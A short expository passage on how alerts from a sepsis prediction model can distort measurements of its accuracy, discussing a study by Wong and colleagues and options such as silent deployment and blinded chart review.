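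Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the four health systems adopted the new version, and all four had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large new distortion less likely but don't rule it out, because 30 prevented cases and 30 extra diagnoses, for example, would leave the total unchanged.

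The cleanest solution is to run a model silently, so that its scores can't affect treatment, and compare the scores with what happens to patients. Wong and colleagues considered testing both versions this way but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital about to introduce its first model can still do this. Once alerts are in use, doctors who haven't seen the scores can review a sample of records and decide who had sepsis. This removes the distortion from extra orders, but it can't count the cases that treatment prevented. Measuring those would require withholding some alerts at random, which is hard to justify once doctors believe the alerts save lives.
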